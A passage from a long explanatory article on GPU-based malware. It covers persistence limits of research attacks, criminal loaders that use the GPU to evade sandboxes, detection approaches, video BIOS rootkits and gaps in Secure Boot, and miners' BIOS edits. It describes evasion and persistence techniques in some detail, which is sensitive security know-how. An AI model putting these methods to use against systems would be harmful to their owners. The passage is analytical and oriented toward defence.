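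How long the entry lasts depends on how busy the machine is. The network card shares the cache with the GPU, so network traffic gradually displaces the malicious entry. The researchers measured this on a desktop running Linux 3.16.

| Network activity | Average traffic | Entry still usable after | If a GPU program kept using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle remote login | 10 bits per second | More than a day | Not tested |
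| Web radio | 130 kilobits per second | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Web video (480p) | 2 megabits per second | 1 minute | At least 1 hour |

At 720p, the next higher video quality, the attack failed even when a GPU program used the entry every minute. A busy server handles far more traffic than a video stream, so the malicious entry would probably not last long there. The technique therefore suits a quiet desktop much better than a data centre. Each entry also covers only the memory that the attacker chose while they still controlled the kernel, whereas a machine without an active IOMMU exposes all of its memory.

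### What the code survives

Of the seven events listed earlier, the 2015 and 2017 attacks clearly survive only the first, the exit of the host program. An orphaned GPU program on Intel graphics lasts only while the video hardware keeps running and the driver does not interfere with it. Reloading NVIDIA's driver removes both the back door in the driver and the altered microcode. The driver reloads at every reboot, and Zhu and colleagues did not show their microcode surviving a power cycle. The attacker would have to gain kernel access again to restore either one.

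This could still help an attacker, since some servers run for months without a restart. But neither study's code wrote to the card's flash chip, so neither is an example of malware that persists in GPU firmware.

The microcode attack also depended on the age of the card. The Tesla C2075 predates NVIDIA's signature requirement. From the Maxwell generation on, unsigned code could still run on the Falcons, but without access to certain hardware features. In the next generation, Pascal, most Falcons also blocked unsigned code from accessing physical memory, which the attack requires. Zhu and colleagues therefore expected signing to hinder or prevent their attack, but they left testing Pascal cards to future work.

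## Have criminals used GPU malware, and can defenders detect it?

Criminals have used GPUs to evade analysis since about 2024, but in much simpler ways than the researchers did in 2015 and 2017. In the documented cases, the GPU does one small job while the malware starts up, and all the harmful code then runs on the CPU.

### The 2021 forum sale

On 8 August 2021, someone on a hacker forum offered to sell a technique for hiding malicious code in GPU memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cyberhack Hides Malicious Code in Your Graphics Card's VRAM*, the seller described a tool that reserved space in video memory, inserted code and executed it from there, where antivirus software could not scan it. The technology site TechSpot reported that the technique needed Windows and OpenCL 2.0 or later, and that the seller had tested it on AMD, NVIDIA and Intel graphics. On 25 August the seller said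 they had sold it.

The only outside support came from VX-Underground, a group that collects malware. It tweeted on 29 August that the GPU, rather than the CPU, executed the "binaries", and promised to demonstrate this soon. If "binaries" meant ordinary Windows programs, the claim can't be literally true, because a GPU's compute cores use a different instruction set.

VX-Underground published some code around that time, but oxis writes in *GPUSleep* that it moved data into GPU memory. Team Jellyfish had already claimed in 2015 to use GPU memory for storage, and nothing shows that the published code was the tool for sale.

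The developer oxis built on this code to make GPUSleep, which hides Cobalt Strike's "beacon", a remote-control program that both security testers and criminals use. A beacon spends most of its time asleep between contacts with its operator. GPUSleep copies the sleeping beacon to video memory, overwrites the original with zeros, and restores it before the beacon wakes up. The beacon always runs on the CPU. This technique can defeat a scan of host memory, but oxis called the use case "very limited" and did not expect to see it in a real operation.

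### CoffeeLoader

There is much better evidence for CoffeeLoader, Windows malware that downloads and runs other malware. According to Zscaler's *CoffeeLoader*, published in March 2025, it dates from around September 2024. Its packer poses as Armoury Crate, a utility from the computer maker ASUS, so Zscaler named the packer Armoury. It works in three steps:

1. The CPU runs a routine in the fake ASUS file, which unpacks the code that will use the GPU.
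2. This code gives the GPU an encoded block of data, a key and a one-line GPU program, which combines the data with the key by XOR.
3. The GPU returns the result to the CPU, which decrypts the actual malware and runs it.

This is essentially the 2010 unpacker, with the same trivial cipher. As in 2010, the GPU step keeps the malware from unpacking in a virtual machine without a working GPU, such as the sandboxes where security companies automatically run suspicious files. Zscaler thinks the developer probably adapted an open-source demonstration.

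CoffeeLoader's other techniques, such as encrypting its memory while it sleeps, all run on the CPU. Some versions survive a reboot by creating a scheduled task in Windows, which requires a file on the disk. Zscaler also reported that its own sandbox had detected the campaign. Vendors have an interest in reporting such successes, but the detection does suggest that the GPU step makes the malware harder to detect, not impossible.

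### GPUGate

In August 2025, the security company Arctic Wolf found a campaign aimed at IT workers in Western Europe. The attackers bought Google ads for GitHub Desktop, a popular tool for programmers, that led to a fake installer. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes how the installer used the GPU to determine whether to decrypt its payload.

The installer looks for OpenCL and a GPU, and exits if it can't use them. It then runs a GPU program that counts the characters in the GPU's name. If there are at least ten, the program returns the correct decryption key, and otherwise it returns a fake one. The CPU does the decryption and runs the result. A scheduled task restarts the malware whenever the user logs in.

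The name check is weaker than Arctic Wolf suggested. Arctic Wolf gave "VMware SVGA" as an example of a virtual graphics card the check might catch, and counted the name as ten characters. It has eleven, and even a ten-character name would pass. The requirement for a working GPU probably does most of the filtering.

The correct key is a constant inside the GPU program, protected by very weak encryption. Once analysts had removed that encryption, they could read the key and decrypt the payload on any computer, although Arctic Wolf also wrote that the mechanism prevents static analysis, meaning the study of a file without running it. The installer's size was a cruder defence that didn't involve the GPU. At about 128 MB, the file was too large for many online sandboxes to accept.

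### Cases from 2026

CoffeeLoader was still in use in November 2026. Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that a new version was spreading through Retadup, an old worm whose servers law enforcement had seized in 2019. According to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026), this version does its GPU decryption through OpenGL, an interface for drawing graphics. The developers have kept the GPU step and rewritten it for a different interface, so it probably still works.

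Mining malware is a separate category because it uses the GPU only for its computing power. A 2026 example is SANSAR, which Elastic Security Labs observed in late October. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), the attackers got in through an exposed service of Ray, software that distributes computing jobs across machines, and then installed ordinary CPU and GPU miners.

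All of SANSAR's hiding methods run on the host. A kernel module conceals files and processes, and an altered boot image on the disk reloads that module at every start. The attackers also installed a modified version of the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to check a GPU. It removes entries from the process list, reports that the GPU is 0% busy, and fakes a plausible temperature of 36 to 46 °C and power draw of 100 to 200 watts.

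### Traces on the host

SANSAR undermines the most obvious way to detect GPU malware, which is to list the processes using the GPU. An administrator who runs nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard tool, on an infected machine sees output that the attacker controls. A clean copy of the library might give more accurate output, though the kernel module could still interfere. Power readings taken outside the operating system, such as from the server's power supply, would be harder to fake.

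Even a process list that malware has not tampered with has gaps. CoffeeLoader and GPUGate need the GPU only briefly, so a tool that checks every few seconds could easily miss them. The list also doesn't show what a GPU program is doing, and the 2015 forensics study showed that an orphaned GPU program may have no process to list.

A defender can also record which programs load GPU libraries. An installer has little reason to load OpenCL, so GPUGate should stand out. CoffeeLoader is harder to spot because it poses as a utility for gaming PCs, and people expect such a utility to use the GPU. Its developer may have chosen the disguise for that reason.

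Monitoring the call that passes the GPU program to the library would work better. Armoury passes its program to OpenCL as source code, and GPUGate appears to do the same after decrypting its program on the host, so software that recorded this call would capture the malicious code in readable form. This would work less well against malware that came with a precompiled GPU program, because the defender would have to interpret machine code.

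NVIDIA's driver sits below the libraries. On Linux, programs send it requests through special device files, and the security company Quarkslab notes that unprivileged users can make most of these requests. A monitor in the kernel could log them without relying on NVIDIA's library, so SANSAR's modified copy would not affect the log. But every legitimate GPU application makes such requests too, and an attacker who controls the kernel can disable the monitor. The log also would not show code that a control processor on the card runs by itself.

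### Dumps of GPU memory

Copying video memory would help most against malware that uses the card for storage. While GPUSleep is hiding a beacon, video memory contains an exact copy of it, which an ordinary malware scanner could recognise if it could read that memory. There are also clues on the host, where the beacon's old memory is still allocated but full of zeros, and where the code that will restore the beacon has to stay.

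Timing limits what a dump of video memory can reveal. GPUSleep frees its video memory when the beacon wakes, and a dump taken after CoffeeLoader has started would contain at most leftovers from decoding. By then the malware is in host memory, where existing tools can look for it. An attacker could also encrypt the stored data and keep the key on the host. The dump also excludes the control processors' own memory and the flash chip, so it can't rule out malicious microcode or firmware.

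### Monitoring how the GPU behaves

A third approach is to measure a program's effects instead of inspecting its code. A side channel is information that a computation gives away indirectly, for example through its timing or power use. Attackers normally use side channels to steal secrets, but *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to check whether a GPU program was behaving as it should.

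ShadowScope relies on the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory reads. The defender first runs a trusted program and saves its pattern of readings as a reference. Short marker functions before and after each GPU program produce a distinctive signal, so ShadowScope can split a long recording into segments and compare each one with the right reference. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference is above 0.8. ShadowScope raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

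The researchers tested four attacks on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. The table gives averages across the programs they tested.

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that diverts a program to malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer, which flips bits by accessing memory very rapidly | 100% | 4% |
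| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

The detection rates are good, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At a rate of 4%, a server running 1,000 harmless jobs a day would produce about 40 false alarms. The rate was 25% for one sorting program, because it finished before the counters had taken enough readings. Other work on the same GPU also distorts the readings, and data centres often share GPUs between jobs.

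Almusaddar and colleagues proposed a hardware version, ShadowScope+, that would take readings faster and check them on the chip. In a simulation of a GPU from the old Fermi generation, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% at worst. The circuit cannot be added to existing cards. The researchers acknowledged that the software version has measurable overhead but gave no comparable figure for it.

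ShadowScope would not have caught any of the criminal malware above. It checks a known program for signs of hijacking, whereas CoffeeLoader and GPUGate bring their own GPU programs, for which no trusted reference exists. NVIDIA's profiling interface can monitor only GPU programs in the same context as the profiler, so a separate malicious process would show up as interference at most. The design also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the counters, but malicious firmware might be able to.

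It seems better suited to detecting the hijacking that Zhu and colleagues demonstrated in 2017, when they altered a GPU program while it was running. Even then, it might miss a careful attacker, because swapping additions for subtractions, as Zhu's team did, could leave the number of instructions and memory accesses almost unchanged.

*WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the same kind of hijacking more directly by checking certain jumps in a GPU program before the GPU makes them. WarpGuard stopped the test attacks at the jumps it protected. But Santos-Grueiro assumes that the original program is harmless and that the host, driver and firmware are trustworthy, so WarpGuard isn't a malware detector either.

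### Has anyone found an implant in GPU firmware?

There appears to be no public report of malicious code in GPU firmware outside a laboratory. None of the criminal cases above involved firmware. The detection methods described here would mostly miss such code.

How much this absence proves depends on how hard people have looked. Security companies do search the software that starts a computer, and they still find new malware there. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (Securelist, October 2026) describes malware that attacks the host's boot process. Hardly anyone checks the flash chips of graphics cards this way. Even GPU tricks used by malware on the host may go unreported, since Zscaler says it usually leaves out the details of how malware unpacks itself. It made an exception for CoffeeLoader because the packer was so unusual.

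A better reason to think such implants are rare, at least among ordinary criminals, is that criminals don't need them. CoffeeLoader and GPUGate needed only a scheduled task to persist, and SANSAR's attackers used an altered boot image. A clean reinstall would remove all of these, but most victims won't do one until they notice the infection. A spy agency with a few valuable targets might well decide that a firmware implant was worth the effort.

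The lack of public reports is only weak evidence against that second kind of attacker, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a GPU firmware implant is in use somewhere, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it by now if it were. The lack of reports should lower their 10% estimate only to about 8%. For a mass campaign with a 90% chance of discovery, the same starting estimate would fall to about 1%.

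## Can a tampered video BIOS infect the computer it is plugged into?

A tampered video BIOS can infect a host that runs the card's option ROM without checking it. Heasman (2007), in *Implementing and Detecting a PCI Rootkit*, tested several rootkits of this kind on a popular graphics card. Most PCs now come with UEFI Secure Boot, which should refuse to run an altered option ROM. But owners can turn it off, and at least one manufacturer shipped desktop boards on which it checked nothing by default. Secure Boot also does not check the microcode that runs on the card itself.

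### What the image contains

The Linux kernel documentation for nova-core, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, describes the video BIOS as separate images stored one after another in the flash chip. The table shows the layout for the GA102, a gaming and workstation chip from the Ampere generation.

| Part | Contents | What runs or reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy image | Start-up code for older PCs | Host CPU |
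| Tables and scripts | Settings for the card, and steps for initialising it | Legacy start-up code, the host's driver or a control processor |
| UEFI image | A simple graphics driver for use before the operating system loads | Host CPU |
| Two secure firmware images | Signed microcode | Control processors on the card |

The first and third rows are the option ROM. UEFI is the modern standard for the firmware that starts a PC, and "legacy" refers to the older BIOS it replaced. Many cards carry code for both.

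The tables and scripts belong partly to both sides. NVIDIA's *BIOS Information Table* describes an index that both the BIOS code and the driver use. The index points to settings for memory, clock speeds, voltages, power and fans, the kind that cryptocurrency miners later edited. Nova-core looks for it inside the legacy image, so the driver reads that image even on a modern PC that never runs the code in it.

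One piece of the microcode runs in Heavy Secure mode, the most privileged mode of NVIDIA's control processors, which is meant only for code that NVIDIA has signed. After a GPU reset, this code loads more microcode onto two other control processors, which do the essential initialisation. The driver later uses the same code to set aside a region of video memory that only Heavy Secure code can access.

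### How the host comes to run code from the card

A PC's own firmware can't include a driver for every device that someone might plug in. The PCI standard therefore lets a card bring its own start-up code. On a legacy PC, the sequence is as follows:

1. The motherboard's firmware scans the bus to find out which devices are present.
2. It checks standard registers on each device to see whether the device has an option ROM.
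3. It looks for a fixed marker at the start of the ROM and copies the contents into the host's memory.
4. The host CPU runs the start-up code in that copy.

No step in this sequence checks who wrote the code. A graphics card's code also stays active afterwards. It installs itself as the handler for the video interrupt, a service that other software calls to put text on the screen, so the CPU runs the card's code again on every such call.

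UEFI firmware does much the same, but it loads a driver from the ROM. *UEFI Validation Option ROM Validation Guidance*, a Microsoft document for PC manufacturers by Manan, Cox and Lin, explains that when a card has both a legacy and a UEFI image, a setting in the PC's firmware determines which one it uses. In the UEFI-compatible setting, the firmware prefers the UEFI image but may fall back on the legacy one.

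### Heasman's PCI rootkit

In early 2006, Heasman presented a way to hide a rootkit in a motherboard's BIOS. Some motherboards already rejected unsigned BIOS updates, but he knew of no PCI card that did, so expansion cards were an easier target.

The attacker needed only administrator rights on Windows to rewrite the flash chip on many newer cards, without opening the case. An attacker might get these rights through a remote exploit, or could instead infect a card before the victim installed it.

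A tampered video BIOS runs before Windows is in memory, and Windows changes the state of the machine drastically as it starts, so running first is not enough to control the operating system. Heasman found that the Windows versions of the time called the video interrupt fairly late during startup, after the kernel had loaded. His code intercepted that call and altered the kernel's data so that the CPU would later run the attacker's code with kernel privileges.

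After a reinstall, the same code would run at the next boot and could infect the fresh copy of Windows. If someone moved the card to another PC, the rootkit might not work there, because that PC's version of Windows might have a different kernel layout. Heasman thought this was why ordinary malware authors, who want to infect as many machines as possible, would leave the technique to attackers with specific targets.

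He also described how the rootkit could update itself before Windows started. Many network cards have an option ROM for booting a computer over the network, and the rootkit could use this code to download a new version of itself. A firewall running on Windows would not detect the traffic.

### Finding a rootkit in an option ROM

Heasman's rootkits used the card only as storage. They didn't run on the GPU or hide in memory that the host's kernel couldn't read, so he recommended looking first for changes to the kernel, as with any other rootkit.

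The next step is to copy the option ROM from both the card and the host's memory, and compare each copy with a clean version from the manufacturer. The two copies can differ even without tampering, because a ROM may discard its start-up code after use. Clean versions were also hard to get. In a brief survey, Heasman found that most manufacturers offered only their latest release.

If a ROM doesn't match, an analyst has to disassemble its code. The warning signs Heasman listed include references to parts of Windows, heavily obfuscated code, a declared device type that doesn't match the card, and code that takes over an interrupt unrelated to the card's function. The last sign works poorly on graphics cards because they have a good reason to take over the video interrupt, which his rootkit also used.

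Copying the ROM from the card generally requires kernel access, and on an infected machine a rootkit may control the kernel and supply a clean copy. Reading the flash chip with separate hardware would avoid this.

Heasman expected the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip then becoming common in new PCs, to stop such attacks. With a TPM, the boot process can hash each option ROM and compare the result with a known value. But the hash covers only what the firmware can read. TianoCore's *Do not use hidden PCI Option ROM Regions*, part of a guide from the main open-source UEFI project, warns that some option ROMs load extra code that the firmware could not read when it computed the hash.

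### What Secure Boot checks

Secure Boot goes further and blocks untrusted code. Microsoft (2025) lists option ROMs among the code that Secure Boot authenticates, along with bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. The PC's firmware keeps a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden ones, and either list can also include hashes of individual programs. The firmware runs a program only if the first list covers it and the second does not.

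Most PCs trust a Microsoft certificate for other companies' boot software. The maker of a graphics card sends its UEFI driver to Microsoft, which signs it. If an attacker changes the driver afterwards, the signature no longer matches, and the PC's firmware should refuse to load the driver, which may leave the user with only a black screen.

Heasman's original method would fail for a simpler reason. Legacy option ROMs don't support authentication, so Secure Boot bars them entirely.

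The manufacturer signs only the UEFI driver and then inserts it into the larger ROM, so Microsoft's signature doesn't cover the tables or the microcode. Secure Boot can block a malicious driver, but the code stays in the flash chip and could run if someone moved the card to a PC without Secure Boot.

### Where the check fails

A tampered video BIOS can run most easily on a PC with Secure Boot turned off. If the owner has also enabled legacy support, even a 2007-style ROM can run. OpenSecurityTraining's *Advanced x86* course slides point out that Macs of the time also lacked Secure Boot and loaded option ROMs from external devices, such as Thunderbolt network adapters, so an attacker could plug in a device with a tampered ROM.

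Some PCs had Secure Boot turned on but did not check option ROMs. No signed UEFI option ROMs existed when developers were first building Secure Boot, so TianoCore's code, which many manufacturers base their firmware on, ran option ROMs unchecked by default. Manan and colleagues reported that the problem was still there in August 2013. TianoCore's *Insecure Default Secure Boot Policy for Option ROMs* records a later change to a safer default, after researchers at Intel Security reported the flaw.

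MSI later made the same mistake on its desktop motherboards. Potocki (2023), in *MSI's (in)Secure Boot*, found that his new board would boot any operating system, signed or not. The firmware had separate policies for option ROMs, removable drives and fixed drives, and MSI had set all three to "Always Execute". Windows could detect only that Secure Boot was on. Potocki traced the setting back to the third quarter of 2021 and found it on many other MSI desktop boards, but not on MSI's laptops or in the firmware he checked from six other makers.

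MSI said it chose the setting on purpose, for compatibility with the thousands of components that contain option ROMs. It promised new firmware with "Deny Execute" as the default, but did not say whether this would apply to option ROMs as well as drives. Owners who never update their motherboard's firmware would keep the old setting.

A third gap is validly signed code that has a security hole. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identifies 11 old Microsoft-signed bootloaders that an attacker could use to start unsigned code. The victim doesn't need to have the affected software, because the attacker can bring a copy. Microsoft added all 11 to the forbidden list on 9 June 2026.

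These programs are stored on disk, so they don't give an attacker a way to persist on a graphics card. But option ROMs could have the same problem. If an old, signed graphics driver had a serious bug, an attacker could write that driver to a card, and the firmware would run it until someone added it to the forbidden list.

### The 2026 certificate change

Microsoft used to sign both option ROMs and third-party bootloaders with one certificate, which was issued in 2011 and expired on 27 June 2026. Microsoft replaced it with two, one for bootloaders and one for option ROMs, called Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023. A PC that needs a graphics card's option ROM can now trust the option ROM certificate without also trusting every third-party bootloader that Microsoft signs.

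The expiry didn't close any of the gaps above because, as ESET explains, firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. Old option ROMs, including any that turn out to be vulnerable, still work on any PC that trusts the 2011 certificate. PCs that never receive the new certificates will keep starting normally, but Microsoft warns that they can no longer get updates to the forbidden list. They will therefore continue to accept option ROMs that are later found to be dangerous.

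The change may also cause trouble for honest manufacturers. *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) announced that from October 2025 Microsoft would return two signed copies of each option ROM, one for each certificate, and would stop using the 2011 certificate when it expired. An option ROM that Microsoft first signs today should therefore fail on a PC that trusts only the 2011 certificate. If the option ROM is on a graphics card, the screen will likely be blank during boot, and some owners will probably turn Secure Boot off to fix it.

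Pratishtha notes that some PCs, such as Microsoft's "Secured-core" models, may not trust third-party option ROMs by default. Microsoft also began requiring yearly security audits of companies that submit code for signing, which might reduce the number of vulnerable drivers it signs.

### Infecting the host and infecting the card

An infected option ROM runs as ordinary CPU code, so security tools can look for it in the host's memory. Removing the card removes the source of the infection, but the rootkit might already have copied itself to the disk.

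Malicious microcode, like that in the 2017 attack on the Tesla C2075, is much harder to see from the host. Secure Boot would not stop it either, because blocking it is left to the card's own signature checks. If the microcode came from the flash chip, it would start before the operating system, so it might be able to use DMA before the operating system has configured the IOMMU.

A PC with perfect Secure Boot could therefore still contain a compromised GPU. A card that rejects all altered microcode could also still supply the host with a malicious option ROM, if the card's checks cover only the microcode and not the whole flash image.

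Altered tables are a less direct threat because the host CPU does not run them as programs. They might make a card unstable or defeat its temperature limits. A driver also reads them with kernel privileges, so a bug in the code that interprets them could conceivably let an attacker use a malformed table to take over the driver.

### Server cards without a display

Data-centre GPUs often have no display output, so they have no obvious need for a graphics driver at boot. The GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100, has no display hardware. Its flash chip still holds images in the PCI option ROM format, according to the Linux kernel documentation, which includes special instructions for finding them. It is unclear whether these images contain any code for the host CPU. NVIDIA's description of the tables includes a marker for "coprocessor" cards that support no displays, so the company evidently builds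 special images for them.

A hardware listing for one A100, posted on NVIDIA's forum under the title *NVIDIA A100 model P1001B Firmware error Video BIOS*, shows the card's memory regions but no option ROM region. If the card has no such region, the host would have nothing to run. This is limited evidence, because the owner was asking for help with a faulty card and a healthy one might look different.

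Other cards that people install in servers clearly do have an option ROM. In another forum post, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Dell 1028:204B*, the owner of a recent NVIDIA card tried it in a server-class AMD system and an old desktop. The card produced a picture during boot despite a fault that kept NVIDIA's driver from starting it, so the host CPU must have run the card's UEFI graphics driver.

The lack of a display driver would not protect the host much by itself, because an option ROM can contain any code, whatever the card is for. It matters more whether the card offers the host an option ROM, and whether an attacker could make it offer one by rewriting the flash chip. Manan and colleagues write that UEFI firmware runs option ROMs only for devices involved in booting. A server that follows this rule should not run the option ROM of a GPU it uses only for computing.

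Server owners can also limit which code Secure Boot allows to run. Dell (2023) describes servers whose owners can remove the Microsoft certificate for third-party code and approve the firmware of individual devices instead. The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes instructions for customising Secure Boot but warns that a custom configuration can be hard to maintain.

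## Why did cryptocurrency miners rewrite video BIOSes?

Miners rewrote video BIOSes to speed up their cards' memory, because memory speed limited how fast they could mine Ethereum. They usually modified cards from AMD's Polaris generation, such as the RX 480 (2016) and RX 580 (2017). An owner with administrator rights on the host could write a new image to the card's flash chip, and this often increased mining speed by 10% or more.

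### The memory limit

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that used "proof of work" until 15 September 2022. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) describes proof of work as a contest in which computers make huge numbers of guesses, and the owner of the one that guesses correctly earns a reward. A miner's income therefore depends on their hash rate, the number of guesses (hashes) their computers make per second.

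Bitcoin miners had switched to custom chips that can do nothing else. Ethereum's developers wanted to discourage this, so they designed an algorithm, Ethash, in which every guess requires reading from a large dataset. According to the specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the dataset began at 1 GiB and grew by about 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. One guess works as follows:

1. The card hashes the header of the new block together with a trial number.
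2. The result determines which 128-byte slice of the dataset the card reads from video memory.
3. The card mixes this slice into the result, which determines the next slice.
4. After 64 slices, the card hashes the mixture again and compares it with the network's current target.

Each address depends on the previous read, according to Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, so the card can't fetch the slices in advance. But a GPU can work on thousands of guesses at once, so some are always ready to read while others wait. The limit is then how much data the memory can deliver per second.

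Each guess reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. An 8 GB RX 480 has a memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s, so it cannot exceed 256 billion ÷ 8,192, or about 31 million hashes per second (31 MH/s). Faster compute cores would not help. In Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021), NVIDIA's RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3070 both started at nearly 52 MH/s because they have the same memory, even though the 3070 has a faster processor.

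That rate is very close to the two cards' theoretical limit of about 53 MH/s at the memory speed they used while mining. The Polaris cards did much worse. *Flashing AMD RX 470/480/570/580 BIOS* (2019), by the mining-software company Kryptex, gives 22 to 24 MH/s for unmodified cards, roughly three quarters of the RX 480's limit, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

### What miners changed

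Video memory stores data in rows and must open a row before reading from it. The memory's "timings" set the minimum waits between such steps. A game often reads several neighbouring pieces of data from an open row, but Ethash reads each slice from a random place, so it has to open rows far more often. In *GDDR5 memory timing details*, nerdralph (2017) calculated that if a card could open only one row every five clock cycles, random 32-byte reads would reach at most 40% of the memory's full speed.

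The video BIOS of an AMD card contains a table with a set of timings for each range of memory speeds. When the card starts, it copies the timings into the memory controller. The sets for higher speeds have longer waits, presumably to keep the memory reliable, so raising the memory's clock speed could slow mining. In *advanced tonga bios editing*, nerdralph (2016) found that mining on an older AMD card was slower at 1.6 GHz than at 1.5 GHz.

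Miners usually applied the shorter waits from a lower speed to higher speeds too. At first they edited the image by hand, but Polaris BIOS Editor soon automated this. SourceForge's *PolarisBiosEditor 1.7.5* page describes a free program with built-in timings "to improve your mining hashrate". Some miners also shortened individual waits. One reader of nerdralph's blog reported that timings from the blogger's own tool raised their hashrate from 28.4 to 31.7 MH/s.

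Miners also edited clock speeds, voltages and power limits. A higher memory clock raises the theoretical maximum memory bandwidth. The compute cores often had capacity to spare, so miners could lower the core clock and voltage to save electricity.

Tom's Hardware's *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?* compared original and modified BIOSes on several Polaris cards. The testers tuned the clocks and voltages with both BIOSes, so the "original" results are better than factory settings would give.

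| Card | Original BIOS | Modified BIOS | Gain | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI RX 580, 4 GB | 22.3 MH/s | 29.1 MH/s | 30% | 120 W, then 143 W |
| Asus RX 570, 4 GB | 23.9 MH/s | 27.4 MH/s | 15% | 109 W, then 112 W |
| XFX RX 480, 8 GB | 26.8 MH/s | 29.6 MH/s | 10% | 136 W, then 140 W |
| Asus RX 580, 4 GB | 24.0 MH/s | 24.7 MH/s | 3% | 120 W both times |

The 30% gain is a little misleading, because the testers also ran that card's cores much faster with the modified BIOS. The RX 480 gives the clearest evidence that timings matter. Its core clock was the same in both tests and its memory clock was slightly lower with the modified BIOS, yet its mining speed rose from about 77% of its theoretical limit to about 88%. A miner would earn 10% more while using 3% more electricity.

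Nobody seems to have counted the modified cards, but there were probably many. Crypto Mining Blog called BIOS modification "the primary choice of crypto miners for a while". McDonald's figures allow a rough estimate. The network reached 643 trillion hashes per second in May 2021, and a typical card managed around 41 MH/s, implying about 16 million cards. In November 2021, the 8 GB RX 580 accounted for about 15% of the GPUs on HiveOS, a popular system for monitoring mining computers. If that share held for the whole network, there were over two million cards of this model alone, and more than 200,000 of them were modified even if only one in ten had a modified BIOS.

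### AMD's driver check

In December 2016, AMD released a Windows driver that checked the video BIOS of Polaris cards. TechPowerUp's *AMD BIOS Signature Check re-enabled with ReLive, Locks out Polaris BIOS Modders* (2016) explains that the driver looked for a hash that matched the factory values. If the driver found no match, it did not load, and Windows used a basic display driver without 3D acceleration. eTeknix reported that the check did not affect AMD's older cards.

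The check was weak because it ran after the card had started with the modified BIOS and was part of host software that the owner could change. Forum users quickly published a modified driver without the check, and Tom's Hardware had to patch AMD's driver in a similar way to test its own modified cards. An effective check has to run on the card itself, as NVIDIA's signature checks do.

The workaround was itself a security risk, because miners who installed a patched driver from a forum gave a stranger's code full control of their machines.

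Miners could later change memory timings without rewriting the flash chip. Crypto Mining Blog describes AMD Memory Tweak, a tool that changes the timings while the card is running. The card loads its timings from the BIOS whenever it starts, so a restart should undo the changes, which makes a bad choice much easier to recover from.

### Unstable and second-hand cards

If the waits are too short, the memory can return wrong data. An occasional error does little harm in mining because it usually spoils only one guess, so a card that seems fine for mining can still be unreliable for other work. Tom's Hardware had to raise the memory voltage to keep its modified cards stable in 3D graphics. Errors can also make a modification look better than it is. Another reader of nerdralph's blog complained that the mining program showed a higher hash rate while the useful output was much lower.

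Serious instability was common enough that miners regularly discussed it on forums. In the Ethereum forum thread *rx 480 nitro 4g 29mh rom*, a miner adapted another user's BIOS for a computer with six cards, and three of them crashed after a few hours. The crashes stopped once the miner lowered the memory speed. A bad BIOS image can also leave a card unable to start, and nerdralph came close to this "a couple times". Mining itself also damaged cards, since running a card day and night can burn out its fans and power components.

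Modified cards then reached people who had never mined. In the forum thread *adrenaline driver signature issues with polaris 20xl rx 570 4gb power color*, the owner of an RX 570 could update the driver only with a patching tool. Another user examined the card's BIOS and found that it had been edited for mining. The advice in the thread was to restore the original image, since reinstalling Windows or the driver would not have helped.

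*radeon rx470 mining version error 43* describes someone who bought a mining edition of the RX 470 for gaming and got a black screen with a warning that the card had no UEFI graphics driver. The motherboard then switched to legacy mode. Secure Boot does not work with legacy option ROMs, so a buyer who wants a picture from such a card during startup may have to disable it and lose the main protection against a malicious card.

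Counterfeiters use the same access to the flash chip to rewrite an old card's BIOS so that it reports the name of a newer, more expensive model. The operating system may then show the false name, even after a reinstall or in another computer. The graphics chip is still the old one, so a performance test or a look under the cooler will usually reveal the fraud.

### NVIDIA's hash-rate limiter

By early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA responded in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, where Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%.

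A limiter that existed only in the driver would have had the same weakness as AMD's check. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, pointed out that miners would need to crack only one driver and could then keep using it. However, PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes NVIDIA as describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS that kept users from removing the limiter. With such a handshake, changing one part should not be enough, because the others would no longer accept it.

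Within a month, NVIDIA itself released a driver that defeated this scheme. The driver, version 470.05, went to developers and people testing early versions of Windows in March 2021. Notebookcheck reported that it raised the RTX 3060's hash rate from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations.

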